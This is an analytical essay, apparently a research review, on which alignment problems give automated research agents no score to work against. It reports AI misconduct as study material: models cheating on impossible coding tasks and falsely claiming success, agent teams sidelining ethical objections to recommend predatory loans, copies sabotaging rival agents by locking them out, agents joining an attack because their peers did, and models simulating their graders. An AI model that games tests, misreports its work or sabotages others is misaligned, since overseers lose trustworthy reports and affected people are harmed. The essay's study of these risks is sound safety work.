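This is the closest published experiment to the missing test, but it concerns social questions rather than alignment, and a person still chose the area. No published study appears to have given agents a lab's list of alignment areas and checked whether they would notice that something was missing.

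### What happened when scientists used AI

Broader evidence on how AI affects the choice of topics concerns human scientists. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, dated 1980 to 2025, and trained a language model to identify those that used AI. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as non-users and received nearly five times as many citations.

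To measure breadth, the study represented each paper's title and abstract as a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. It took samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. This was true in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI-based work cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same conventional work, which suggests that researchers were concentrating on popular results without building on each other's.

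The 4.63% narrowing is the difference between papers that used AI and those that didn't. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so science as a whole doesn't necessarily cover 4.63% less ground. Distance to the farthest paper depends heavily on outliers, although a second measure, based on entropy, also showed narrowing.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI in their data was older machine learning, such as image classifiers, and they left out computer science and mathematics, so the study does not cover alignment research. The scientists they studied also chose their own topics, which agents in the Anthropic studies could not do.

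The likely reason for the narrowing is more relevant to automated alignment research than the size of the narrowing. The amount of available data seemed to matter a lot to where scientists adopted AI, while a topic's funding and original impact had almost no relation to it. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on failures with several good benchmarks for a similar reason, but the researchers chose those failures before any agent started work.

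## Which alignment problems lack a score that agents can work against?

The agents in Anthropic's April and August studies made progress because a server scored every attempt. Several problems that almost any researcher would count as alignment have no such score. These include judging whether all the evidence together shows that a model is safe, deciding where research effort should go, looking for failures nobody has seen yet, getting a model to report what it knows, and working out in theory what alignment requires. The labs' plans mention some of these problems but don't give agents a score to improve.

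### Combining evidence into a safety assessment

An automated alignment program exists to produce an overall safety assessment, so a mistake in that assessment can undo good work everywhere else. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment can be badly wrong even if no agent is scheming and every individual paper is sound. Researchers have to work from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and decide how to combine the results. This would be easy if the results were independent, but research papers tend to share assumptions and methods. A bank that lends to ten families in a town with one factory has the same problem. Each loan may look safe, but if the factory closes, all ten families may default.

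Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest the next model isn't scheming, and that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Made-up numbers help show how much this shared assumption matters. Suppose reviewers initially think there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper reports one test, which a safe model always passes. There is a 90% chance that the shared theory is right, in which case a scheming model passes each test a quarter of the time. If the theory is wrong, a scheming model passes every test.

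For any single paper, the chance that a scheming model passes is

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325.

Reviewers who treat the papers as independent will multiply this figure by itself ten times and get about 0.000013. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is scheming is then

(0.2 × 0.000013) / (0.2 × 0.000013 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.0000033,

or about 1 in 300,000. But the theory is right or wrong for all ten papers at once. The true chance that a scheming model passes every test is 0.9 × 0.25¹⁰ + 0.1, which is almost exactly 0.1. The chance of scheming is therefore

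(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.024,

or about 1 in 41. The reviewers were right about the reliability of every paper, and their conclusion was still too optimistic by a factor of more than 7,000.

| Number of papers, all reassuring | Chance of scheming if the papers were independent | Chance of scheming given the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 2.5% |
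| 10 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

After about five papers, more papers based on the same theory add almost nothing. An eleventh paper based on a different theory, even if it were no more reliable, would cut the chance from 2.4% to 0.8%. Ninety more papers based on the old theory could not cut it that far.

Reviewers might protect themselves by giving agent-written papers less weight. The downside would then be slower progress rather than misplaced confidence. But they would have to know how much less weight to give. In the example, the final figure depends almost entirely on the chance that the theory is wrong, which none of the ten papers measures. A 1% chance puts the figure at about 0.25%, and a 30% chance puts it at 7%.

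Some shared weaknesses are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them seem connected. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If the next model learns to manipulate its own training, all the papers that had ruled this out will be wrong at the same time.

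Human science has the same problem. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. Experiments eventually showed that they were wrong, and nothing terrible happened in the meantime. If researchers wrongly conclude that a model is aligned, they might discover the mistake only after deploying it.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make these errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Current agents also don't report their own work reliably. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus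 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time.

One way around the problem is to have an agent pick out the few papers that matter most, but the conclusion then depends on the agent's choice. Another is to replace the papers with a structured argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that training a model through debate can cap the proportion of its outputs that are misaligned, which might be enough where a few mistakes do little harm. The argument assumes that the model doesn't deliberately underperform during training. Relying on one explicit assumption is better than relying on many half-hidden ones, but somebody still has to estimate how likely it is to hold.

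Google DeepMind's plan and OpenAI's 2026 guidelines both include safety cases, the documents that would contain the assessment, but how to weigh the evidence in them remains unsolved. Bowkis and colleagues note that people currently make this judgement, sometimes only implicitly, as when Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6. No published experiment appears to have asked agents to make it.

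Agents could practise on a version with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well they predict sets of related events. For example, an agent could estimate the chance that several companies in one industry will all miss their targets, and be scored once the results were in. An agent that treated the companies as independent would score badly over many such questions. This would test whether agents can account for dependence in their estimates, but an agent can usually guess what the events in a forecast have in common, while in alignment the shared assumption may be one that nobody has noticed.

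### Choosing which directions to pursue

The eleventh-paper example also shows why breadth matters in research. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research, which includes judging whether the work is broad enough, among the tasks that people supervise badly.

None of the labs' lists includes steering as an area. Work in the listed areas produces a method, a measurement or an argument about a model, while steering produces decisions about the areas themselves, such as how much computing power interpretability should get. An interpretability team can't settle that question about its own work. Managers decide it as part of running a lab, so it doesn't look like a research problem, and nobody would think to assign it to a research agent.

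OpenAI has at least noticed that work can fall between teams. Its job advertisement for a *Research Program Manager, Alignment* asks for someone to help with alignment and safety priorities "that don't otherwise have an owner". The duties are mainly practical, such as writing project plans and chasing decisions. The role would help with a problem that the team already considers a priority, but would do little for one that nobody has raised.

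Paul Christiano gives a good example of what steering involves in *Returning to ARC* (2026), where he explains why he went back to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organization that works on alignment theory. He sorts most current alignment research into three groups:

- Some researchers try to shape how models generalize. Christiano thinks these approaches are likely to succeed or fail together, because very capable models may learn to pursue whatever training rewards, however developers set up the details.
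- Others build monitoring and controls to stop a model from doing harm. These may also fail together, at the point where people can't recognize malicious behaviour even when an AI system points it out.
- Others try to detect misalignment. If they succeed, developers may still have no good way to fix it.

Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, so he wants more people working on an approach that could still work if they do. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, and estimates that its work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

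These are one researcher's guesses, and they favour the organization he runs. But his argument applies the same reasoning to research programs as the calculation did to the ten papers. If three programs rest on one assumption, funding a fourth that doesn't may be worth more than expanding any of them. An agent could write an argument like this today, but nobody could grade it. Even Christiano expects to need 6 to 12 months to find out whether his own bet has failed, and it could take far longer to learn whether the whole portfolio was right.

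Christiano also doubts that AI will take over this kind of work soon. He warns that AI systems' strategic decisions and conceptual research may remain "slop" because training optimizes for short-term performance. ARC's hiring is consistent with this view. It wants an automation lead to help automate its technical work as quickly as possible, and a chief of staff to manage everything except research direction.

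In the published alignment experiments, agents decided only which methods to use. A first test of whether agents can steer a project could use the records of a finished one. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving an agent the project's notes, code and meeting records up to some point, then comparing its continuation with what the human researchers did. Testing whether an agent can choose between projects is harder, because a good comparison requires a field where people now agree which directions were worth funding, which isn't yet true of alignment.

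### Failures that are new, rare or slow

The labs' plans include looking for unknown faults in models. OpenAI's 2023 plan included an automated search for problematic behaviour, and Google DeepMind wants to find the situations in which a trained model would still behave badly. Agents can help with this search, but they need a way to measure a fault before they can fix it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their August study. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother measuring, though they could become dangerous in stronger ones. For these failures, they write, automated researchers "have nothing to hill-climb against".

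Agents might even make an unmeasured failure worse, because fixing one fault can strengthen another. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant parts of a prompt change, can reinforce the model's existing misaligned tendencies. So when they had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they scored all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. That rule would not have covered a failure that had no score.

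A check can also be too weak to catch a drop in performance that researchers do measure. On Chen and colleagues' test of whether a model follows instructions, scores fell with the winning method for each of the ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them. All ten methods still passed because the test had only 200 questions, too few to reliably distinguish drops of that size from noise.

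Rare failures are hard to score even when everyone knows about them. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, and an agent finds a method that halves the rate. To see the improvement clearly, a researcher would need about 240,000 conversations with each version of the model, which would produce around 24 failures before the fix and 12 after. An agent that tries 150 methods would need about 36 million conversations.

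Some failures may appear only when an agent works on a task for days, and these would be slow to test for. In the August study, training took about 30 minutes per method, and the automated audits lasted at most five turns of conversation. If one test took 48 hours, a team of five agents with 48 hours could test only five methods if each agent ran one test at a time, while the August teams tested about 150. A lab could run more tests in parallel, but each would need its own computing power. Chen and colleagues worry that progress on alignment would then lag behind progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

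They propose several ways to give agents something to work with:

- A forecaster would predict new failures from a model's training, its abilities and the failures of earlier models. Researchers could train it on past generations, by having it predict the failures of one generation from what they knew about the generation before.
- Better statistics would estimate very rare risks without waiting for them to happen.
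- Another tool would turn a few examples of a newly found failure into a realistic test that the model can't easily recognize as a test.
- For slow failures, a different forecaster would predict which fixes are likely to work, so that only the most promising ones get a long test.

The tool for building tests seems the most practical of these, since people already do that work. OpenAI built new evaluations for long tasks after one of its models misbehaved in ways that the existing evaluations missed. But the tool can help only after somebody has noticed a failure. The forecaster of new failures is the only proposal that might help before then. It would have little data to learn from, because each developer has released few generations of models, and it would probably be least reliable on failures unlike any seen before.

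### Getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge is one of the problems that Chen and colleagues set aside as hard to supervise. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains it with a distinction that Christiano and others introduced. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents as true, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence they can see.

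*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same measurements, so they can reward a correct answer about the temperature. Nobody recorded whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may have a good idea of whether it was sunny, but the developers can't check its answer.

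Suppose an AI infers from its measurements that the sky was cloudy one hot afternoon, while the developers would assume from the heat that it was sunny. An honest AI answers "cloudy", while a human simulator answers "sunny" and the developers approve. The two systems give the same answers and get the same reward on every question that the developers can check, so asking more questions about temperature would not distinguish them.

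Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They use a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what, including the AI's decision and its reward. No arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because the developers can't base a reward on something they don't observe. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if all the training feedback is correct.

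The theorem rules out certainty, but training could still produce honest systems most of the time. It also leaves open methods that examine a model's internals, and it applies only to idealized agents that choose the best action however their environment changes, which current models do not do. Optimists can point to evidence in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that models often have some idea of whether their answers are right, and that signals inside models track the truth. The method in that paper varies the quality of oversight during training, so that developers can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. This might work, but the theorem implies that good behaviour on checkable questions would not be enough to prove it.

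An agent that maximizes a score based on behaviour can't tell from that score whether it has built an honest model or one that simulates the people grading it. The simulator might even score higher, because it gives the answers the graders expect on questions where they are wrong. This makes the problem hard for a lab to delegate to agents.

None of the three labs' lists has a heading for latent knowledge. Google DeepMind's amplified oversight comes closest, since it aims for feedback that takes the system's own reasons into account. OpenAI works on a related problem. Its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that wants models to check their own work and report their limitations honestly, including through research on "confessions". OpenAI also wants applicants who care about methods that can be "tested, trained, published, and deployed". This is sensible for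 a company, but it favours the parts of honesty that people can already test.

No published experiment appears to have set research agents to work on latent knowledge. An easier version would use a model that hides something people already know. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using models trained to withhold information to test ways of drawing it out. An agent could then be scored on, for example, the share of withheld facts that its method recovers. But a method that works on facts people already know might still fail when only the model knows the answer.

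### Theory, and the part that agents can check

Theoretical research tries to show that a safety method would work on any model of a certain kind, including models that don't exist yet. Google DeepMind's plan leaves out agent foundations and formal methods, and in 2023 Leike mentioned theoretical guarantees only as a hope for later.

Agents can already help with proofs. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a harness that turns arguments in theoretical computer science into proofs that a computer can check. It completed several research-level problems, including some with long chains of dependent steps. The problems were not about alignment, but some alignment theory uses the same kind of mathematics. For example, *How to Avoid Debate* proves that a person can efficiently verify certain complicated computations by interacting with a single AI model, without a second model to argue against it. An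 agent could plausibly formalize a proof like that.

A checked proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but alignment theorists spend much of their effort on the assumptions. Friedl and colleagues had to define an agent, a latent fact and honesty before proving their theorem. A computer could confirm every step of the proof without showing that their definition of honesty fits a real chatbot. The system in *Turing Agent* checks that a formal statement matches the informal claim behind it, which catches translation errors. That check doesn't settle whether the informal claim is the right one for alignment, which is a fuzzy question.

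ARC has found a way to give part of its theory a score. Its long-term aim is to explain how a neural network works well enough to predict rare behaviour without waiting to see it. The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, starts with a much simpler case. Contestants receive the weights of a small network with random weights and have to estimate its average output over random inputs:

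E[M(X)], where X is drawn from a normal distribution.

The network has eight hidden layers of 256 units each. The obvious method is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. ARC hopes contestants will find better methods that work directly from the weights. It scores each entry by mean squared error within a limit on computation. ARC encourages contestants to use language models, and says it is excited that it can now make progress on some of its core problems by improving a well-defined metric.

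An entry from July scored well without explaining anything about a particular network. In August, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reported that the entry scored 4.2 times better than random sampling on 50 public test networks. It improved the sampling by using a carefully chosen set of points, the same for every network, and a faster way of multiplying matrices. ARC allows such entries because it wants the best algorithm, which it expects will not use sampling. If so, the score will eventually lead people to the explanations ARC wants, but if not, agents could keep raising the score for a long time without getting any closer to understanding a trained model. ARC itself isn't sure it could draw general lessons from strong entries written mainly by language models.

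The contest is still the best example of a theoretical alignment problem that agents can work on. Christiano says that researchers at ARC already use AI extensively. But human researchers needed years of theoretical work to turn the question of whether an AI system might undermine human control into a question about the average output of a random network, and agents in the contest work only on the second question.

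### Practice problems with known answers

Most of these problems lack a score because nobody has the right answers to compare an agent's work with. Bowkis and colleagues propose two substitutes for which the right answers are known.

The first is a task that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't. Suppose an agent reviews a set of medical studies and concludes that a drug is safe. A specialist can tell whether the conclusion is sound. Researchers then ask people with no medical training to judge the same review, with and without a method meant to help them, such as a debate between two AI systems. If the method brings their verdicts closer to the specialist's, it has passed a test that resembles the problem of people supervising AI that knows more than they do. But alignment may need judgements that are beyond the experts too, and a method that helps novices judge as well as specialists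 may not help specialists judge any better.

The second substitute is research that people finished after the agent's training data ended, so the answers are known but the agent hasn't seen them. Researchers could give the agent the early stages of a project and score its judgements against how things turned out. They could also use older, weaker models, which have seen less of the published record. They would have to cut off internet access, which the agents in the August study had, or the agent might look up the result. The supply also shrinks with each new model, as its training data covers more recent work. And finished research covers only problems that people chose and solved, so an agent could do well on it without being able to find a problem that everyone had missed.

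Bowkis and colleagues also suggest two exercises that produce a score from a large body of research:

| Exercise | How it works | What the score would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compactification | An agent condenses many papers into a few new ones. The score is how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. | An error that the original papers share, since a faithful summary would repeat it |
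| Hidden errors | One team has an agent plant errors in a set of papers, and another team tries to find them with help from agents. | Errors that nobody would think to plant |

Compactification might be useful soon because it would give human reviewers less to read. But it would not have corrected the reviewers of the ten papers. Even a perfect summary of those papers would rest on the same theory, and the chance that the model was scheming would still be 2.4%.

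## Which questions lie outside the labs' alignment areas?

An AI system can do exactly what its owner wants and still contribute to an outcome that nobody wants. The labs' plans mostly address whether a single model follows the intentions of its developer or user. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls following those intentions the "thin" sense of alignment. In the "thick" sense, which some writers prefer, a system is aligned only if what it does is also good.

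A plan built on the thin sense of alignment can leave out how groups of AI systems behave, which values a system should hold, whether people keep their influence over society, and whether AI systems have interests of their own. Calling such a question neglected may mean that nobody works on it, or that people do but agents don't. In the first case, a lab would have to hire or fund people to work on it. In the second, those people's share of the research will shrink as agents speed up other areas, unless someone turns the question into tasks that agents can do.

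### Many systems acting together

Most safety research studies a single AI system, often serving a single person. Hammond and colleagues describe three ways in which several systems can fail together. Systems with the same goal may fail to cooperate, like two self-driving cars with incompatible rules for giving way. Systems with different goals may end up in conflict. Systems may also cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by fixing prices.

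They argue that even capable, aligned agents with almost identical objectives can produce disastrous results. One example is the traveller's dilemma, a game devised by the economist Kaushik Basu, in which two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both owners receive the lower number, but the owner whose agent named it gets 2 extra and the other owner loses 2. If both agents say 100, both owners get 100. An agent that says 99 instead gets its owner 101, so the other agent does better by saying 98. Undercutting by 1 always gains 1 over matching the other agent, so two loyal agents that expect each other to reason this way both say 2, and their owners get 2 each.

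If the highest number allowed is a million, the owners disagree over only a few units, so their interests are almost identical. The same reasoning still leads to 2. People who play the game often name high numbers, so agents might too, but not out of loyalty to their owners.

Real agents have done something similar. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

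Collusion would also undermine debate and monitoring, which are on the labs' lists. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of whether such methods would still work if the systems colluded.

### Teams of agents that are less aligned than their members

*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents to test whether a team behaves as well as its members do alone. Each of the 12 tasks had a business goal that conflicted with an ethical one. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a problem based on a real enforcement action by a US federal agency. In the other two, a team wrote software.

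The teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics in all 12 tasks. In one, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. A single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers, saying this would be predatory lending. It scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. A team of copies proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. The team scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

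Shen and colleagues traced the difference to how the teams divided the work. Agents with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, finished their own part without considering the whole problem. When some agents raised ethical concerns, others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations.

The gap was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in agent tasks. Models from other developers also showed a smaller gap, though they started from lower ethics scores. Because the two goals conflicted by design, a team that was simply better at business would tend to score lower on ethics. The study is still good evidence that a developer can't certify a team by testing its members one at a time.

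Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested conflict more directly by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage their rivals, for instance by disabling their accounts or running scripts that repeatedly shut down their work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. However, Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concluded that good coordination does not follow automatically from intelligence or from aligning each agent.

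### Is anyone working on groups of agents?

Researchers are clearly working on multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on it among the 80 they counted up to mid-2024, but by August 2026 two parts of Anthropic had published experiments on it, one of them through the fellows program. Hammond and colleagues' report came from the Cooperative AI Foundation, and its contributors included researchers at Google DeepMind. Others study particular failures, such as collusion, which is the subject of *Colosseum* (2026).

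Less of this work has reached developers' pre-release tests. In August 2026, Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that system cards, the reports published with new models, contained almost no multi-agent evaluations. He found only some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena.

Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks recent incidents show why this matters. In the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers had Claude break a cyberattack into harmless-looking pieces, which they gave to other copies of Claude. Anthropic's monitoring missed the pattern. Anderson acknowledges that the Hugging Face evidence is less clear. The agents probably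 found each other's messages only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have spread misbehaviour without causing it.

An automated alignment program is a large group of agents, so it could fail in these ways too. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could talk to each other. Automated researchers who picked their own problems might also converge on a few of them.

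Another of Anthropic's tests is relevant to how a group would handle a problem that only one agent had noticed. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

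So far, people have done this research, with agents as the subjects. That could change quickly, because Shen and colleagues' tasks produce scores. An agent could look for training methods or team rules that raise the ethics score without hurting business performance much. The models that agents retrained in Chen and colleagues' August study would probably be too weak to run a consultancy, so each attempt would need a larger model and more computing power.

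### Which values should an AI system hold?

The labs put considerable work into making models follow a written set of values. Anthropic has a team for Claude's character, and its *Alignment Science Blog* lists several studies of how to teach a model its specification, the document that describes how the model should behave. One study from October 2025 used more than 300,000 queries that forced a choice between values and found thousands of cases where the specifications contradicted themselves or were open to interpretation. Agents could help find and test such cases, but someone still has to decide what the document should say.

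Training also settles some disagreements without anyone deciding how. Hammond and colleagues cite a finding that the standard way of combining people's preferences in RLHF amounts to a Borda count, a voting method that gives an option one point for every alternative a voter ranks below it. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while the other 40 prefer B to C and C to A. The scores are

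A: 60 × 2 = 120

B: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140

C: 40 × 1 = 40

B wins, although 60% of the raters think A is the best answer. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40, so the answers a developer happens to include in the comparison can change what the model learns to prefer. Some people would consider B the fairer choice because nobody ranks it last. An agent could calculate the winner under every voting rule, but it would have no score to show which rule is right.

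Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI safety, published a list in 2019 of alignment problems that philosophers might help with. They include how to make decisions when other agents can predict them, how to do ethics in a universe that may be infinite, and how to share the benefits of advanced AI. The most basic is what makes philosophical reasoning correct. A specification can tell a model to present several views when experts disagree. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but it would not help a much more capable system make progress on these problems, or help people judge whether it had.

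Researchers, including some at the labs, have proposed methods for choosing values based on voting theory, equality and the idea of a fair contract. But none of the three labs' lists has a heading for Dai's more basic questions, and it is hard to see how anyone would turn those questions into a benchmark. Dai has also argued that solving easily understood safety problems can do harm.

### Gradual loss of human influence

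*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system trying to take over. People influence economies, governments and cultures partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because these systems need them to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. If AI meets these needs better and more cheaply, companies and states that keep relying on people will lose out to those that don't.

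People could lose influence without becoming poorer. In a made-up economy that produces 100 units a year, workers earn 60 and the state taxes all income at 30%, so it collects 30 units, 18 of them from wages. If AI then triples output to 300 while wages stay at 60, the state collects 90 units, still with only 18 from wages. A general strike would have cost the state at least 60% of its revenue before AI, but would now cost it 20% if AI kept everything else running. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on income from natural resources and so have less reason to listen to their citizens.

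The obvious remedies can solve one part of the problem while worsening another. If the state shares out the wealth that AI produces, people will depend on the state for their income just as the state stops depending on them. Aligning each AI system with its user's instructions would not prevent this, because every system could be doing what it was told. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

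*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that their scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. AI development needs working institutions, such as energy markets and stable governments. If those weakened badly enough, progress might stall before people had lost all their influence, though that could be a disaster of its own. The first scenario also relies on competition punishing anyone who keeps people involved. A law that applied to every competitor could remove that pressure, provided the companies that benefit from AI didn't block it.

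Gradual loss of influence fits Google DeepMind's definition of a structural risk. The company's plan leaves out structural risks partly because developers can't solve them alone, and Shah and colleagues call technical work only half of what is needed. These are fair reasons for other people to lead the work, but they don't show that the risk is small or that a developer has nothing to contribute.

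Some of the work would suit agents. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how human influence is changing, using indicators such as AI's share of the economy, the number of major corporate decisions AI systems make, and the complexity of laws. An agent could measure the complexity of decades of legislation fairly easily. Deciding whether a rise means that citizens have lost influence is a fuzzy task. Kulveit and colleagues leave open a similar question, how to tell helpful AI assistance from harmful displacement.

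### Concentration of power

AI could also shift power from most people to a few. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its own people, and replacing them with AI systems that always obey would remove that limit. Better alignment in the thin sense could therefore increase this risk. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse of advanced AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some approaches could improve alignment without increasing that risk, and recommend robustness, AI control and especially good governance. The labs' lists include the first two.

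In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues treat part of the problem as misuse and warn that automation makes someone who wants to do harm less dependent on other people's help. But they define both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's intent, so neither would apply if the head of an AI company used an obedient system to seize power. This would not be a structural risk either, because changing one person's behaviour would have prevented it.

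Some of Google DeepMind's safeguards would still help, such as limiting how many people can access a model's weights on their own. OpenAI's Pachocki has called for preventing extreme concentrations of power but did not set out research problems for it. It is unclear how many people at the labs work on the question, and an agent starting from the published lists would be unlikely to come across it.

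### The moral status of AI systems

The question of whether a system follows people's intentions doesn't cover whether the system has interests that matter for their own sake. Anthropic has done the most visible work on this second question. Kyle Fish leads its model welfare team, according to Arb Research. In August 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters.

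Arb lists no welfare team at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but it deliberately left AI rights out of its survey, so this is weak evidence that those labs have none. The philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in 2025 that some safety measures, such as surveillance and deception, would raise ethical problems if AI systems turned out to matter morally. The labs' own lists include such measures, since AI control involves constant monitoring and many tests work only if the model doesn't know it is being tested.

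Model welfare research would be unusually difficult to hand to agents. The easiest thing to score is what a model reports about its own experience, but developers can train a model to claim feelings or to deny them, so the score might only measure the training. The agents would also be investigating whether systems like themselves deserve protection, and the companies running them would have a financial interest in the answer, so people would have reason to doubt any result.

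### Which questions have people, and which have agents

Some problems without a score also get more attention than the labs' main headings suggest. Anthropic's 2025 recommendations list honesty under scalable oversight, including how to tell when a model is reporting what it believes even when nobody can judge the answer, which is close to eliciting latent knowledge. According to the *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic's auditing agents had also uncovered hidden goals and surfaced worrying behaviour in tests by July 2025.

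The last column of the table covers published work only, and the labs may have run other trials privately.

| Question | Named in a lab's plan | Staffed by people | Tried with research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety assessment | Yes, as safety cases | Yes, at the labs and the AI Security Institute | No known trial |
| Steering a body of research | No heading of its own | Yes, mostly as part of management | No known trial on alignment; agents chose only methods |
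| New, rare or slow failures | Yes | Yes | Partly: agents search for bad behaviour |
| Latent knowledge | Partly, under honesty and oversight | Yes | Only related tasks, such as finding hidden goals |
| Alignment theory | Google DeepMind leaves much of it out | Yes, at ARC and elsewhere | Partly, through ARC's contest |
| Groups of agents | Anthropic lists it under "miscellaneous"; Google DeepMind leaves most of it out | Yes, including at Anthropic | Only as test subjects |
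| Making a model keep to written values | Yes | Yes | Partly, through work on failures such as sycophancy |
| Choosing the values; open philosophical questions | No heading | Yes for value choice; unclear for Dai's basic questions | No known trial |
| Gradual loss of human influence | OpenAI names keeping people involved; Google DeepMind leaves it out | Yes, mostly outside the labs | No known trial |
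| Concentration of power | OpenAI mentions it; Google DeepMind covers some cases as misuse | Some academics; unclear at the labs | No known trial |
| Moral status of AI systems | Only in Anthropic's fellows program | Yes, at Anthropic and among academics | No known trial |

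## Would the missing problems be picked up later?

A problem that no agent works on today does lasting harm only if it is still open when a developer needs the answer. Before then, more capable agents might add it to the agents' list, or people might turn to it once agents take over the routine work. Outside funders might pay for work on it, or a developer might set aside resources for it. But Wei Dai, whose list of philosophical problems came up earlier, fears that progress on the problems everyone can see may shorten the time left for the others.

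### Could later agents complete the list?

Leike's 2023 plan required people to align only one roughly human-level automated researcher, which would then align a better version of itself, and so on. If this works, an incomplete list of problems does little damage, because a later automated researcher can fill in what people left out.

Leike also gave a reason to expect AI to be good at this. He told Filan that language models are on average more creative than people, because a model has seen the whole range of human writing and can draw on all of it. The argument applies well to the missing problems because people have published essays and papers on gradual disempowerment, the moral status of AI and most of the other questions outside the labs' lists, so a capable model has probably read about them.

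Carlsmith made a fuller case in his 2025 essay. Borrowing Leike's term "minimum viable product", he used "alignment MVP" for AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argued that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and then have its help with the rest. People might be able to build an MVP even if they couldn't build the superintelligence unaided.

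Deciding which problems deserve attention is one of those cognitive tasks, so an alignment MVP could by definition extend the list. But getting one is difficult. An agent that excelled at scored tasks but had mediocre judgement about research directions would not qualify, however many papers it produced.

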